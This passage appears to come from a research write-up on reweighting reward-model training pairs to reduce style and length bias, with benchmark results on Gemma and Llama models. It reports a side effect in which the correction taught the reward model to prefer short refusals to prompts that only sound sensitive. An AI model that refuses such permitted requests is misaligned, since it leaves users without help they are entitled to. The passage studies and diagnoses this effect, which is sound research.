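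4. Train a new reward model with those weights. If a weight is negative, flip the pair's label and use the weight without its sign.

The researchers applied the method to about 74,500 pairs from the Skywork seed data. One version used a single target for all subjects, and another used a separate target for each. With the single target, the method flipped 5.3% of the labels. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs with Gemma 2 9B.

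| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| One target for all subjects | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Separate targets by subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The single target raised accuracy on hard pairs by 14.2 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 14.0. The model relied less on style but was not more accurate overall. Separate targets raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

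Most of the improvement on hard pairs came from chat, where accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. The correction barely changed accuracy on programming (29.1% to 29.4%), which a single average would not show.

The single target also had a serious side effect on prompts that sound sensitive but that a model should answer. On RM-Bench's easy pairs of this type, accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause by changing how they treated those pairs. A helpful answer is usually much longer than a refusal, so a correction that penalises length can teach the model to prefer refusing.

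Weights based only on the difference in length worked poorly. With them, the model became more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, which means it had begun to favour plain answers. The loss on RewardBench 2 was also much larger. The weight of 1.83 in the example above could cause the same problem if length often accompanies something users need.

The weights calculated with the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced style bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and, to a lesser extent, in Llama 3.1 8B. But the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target, so the gains could be smaller on new pairs.
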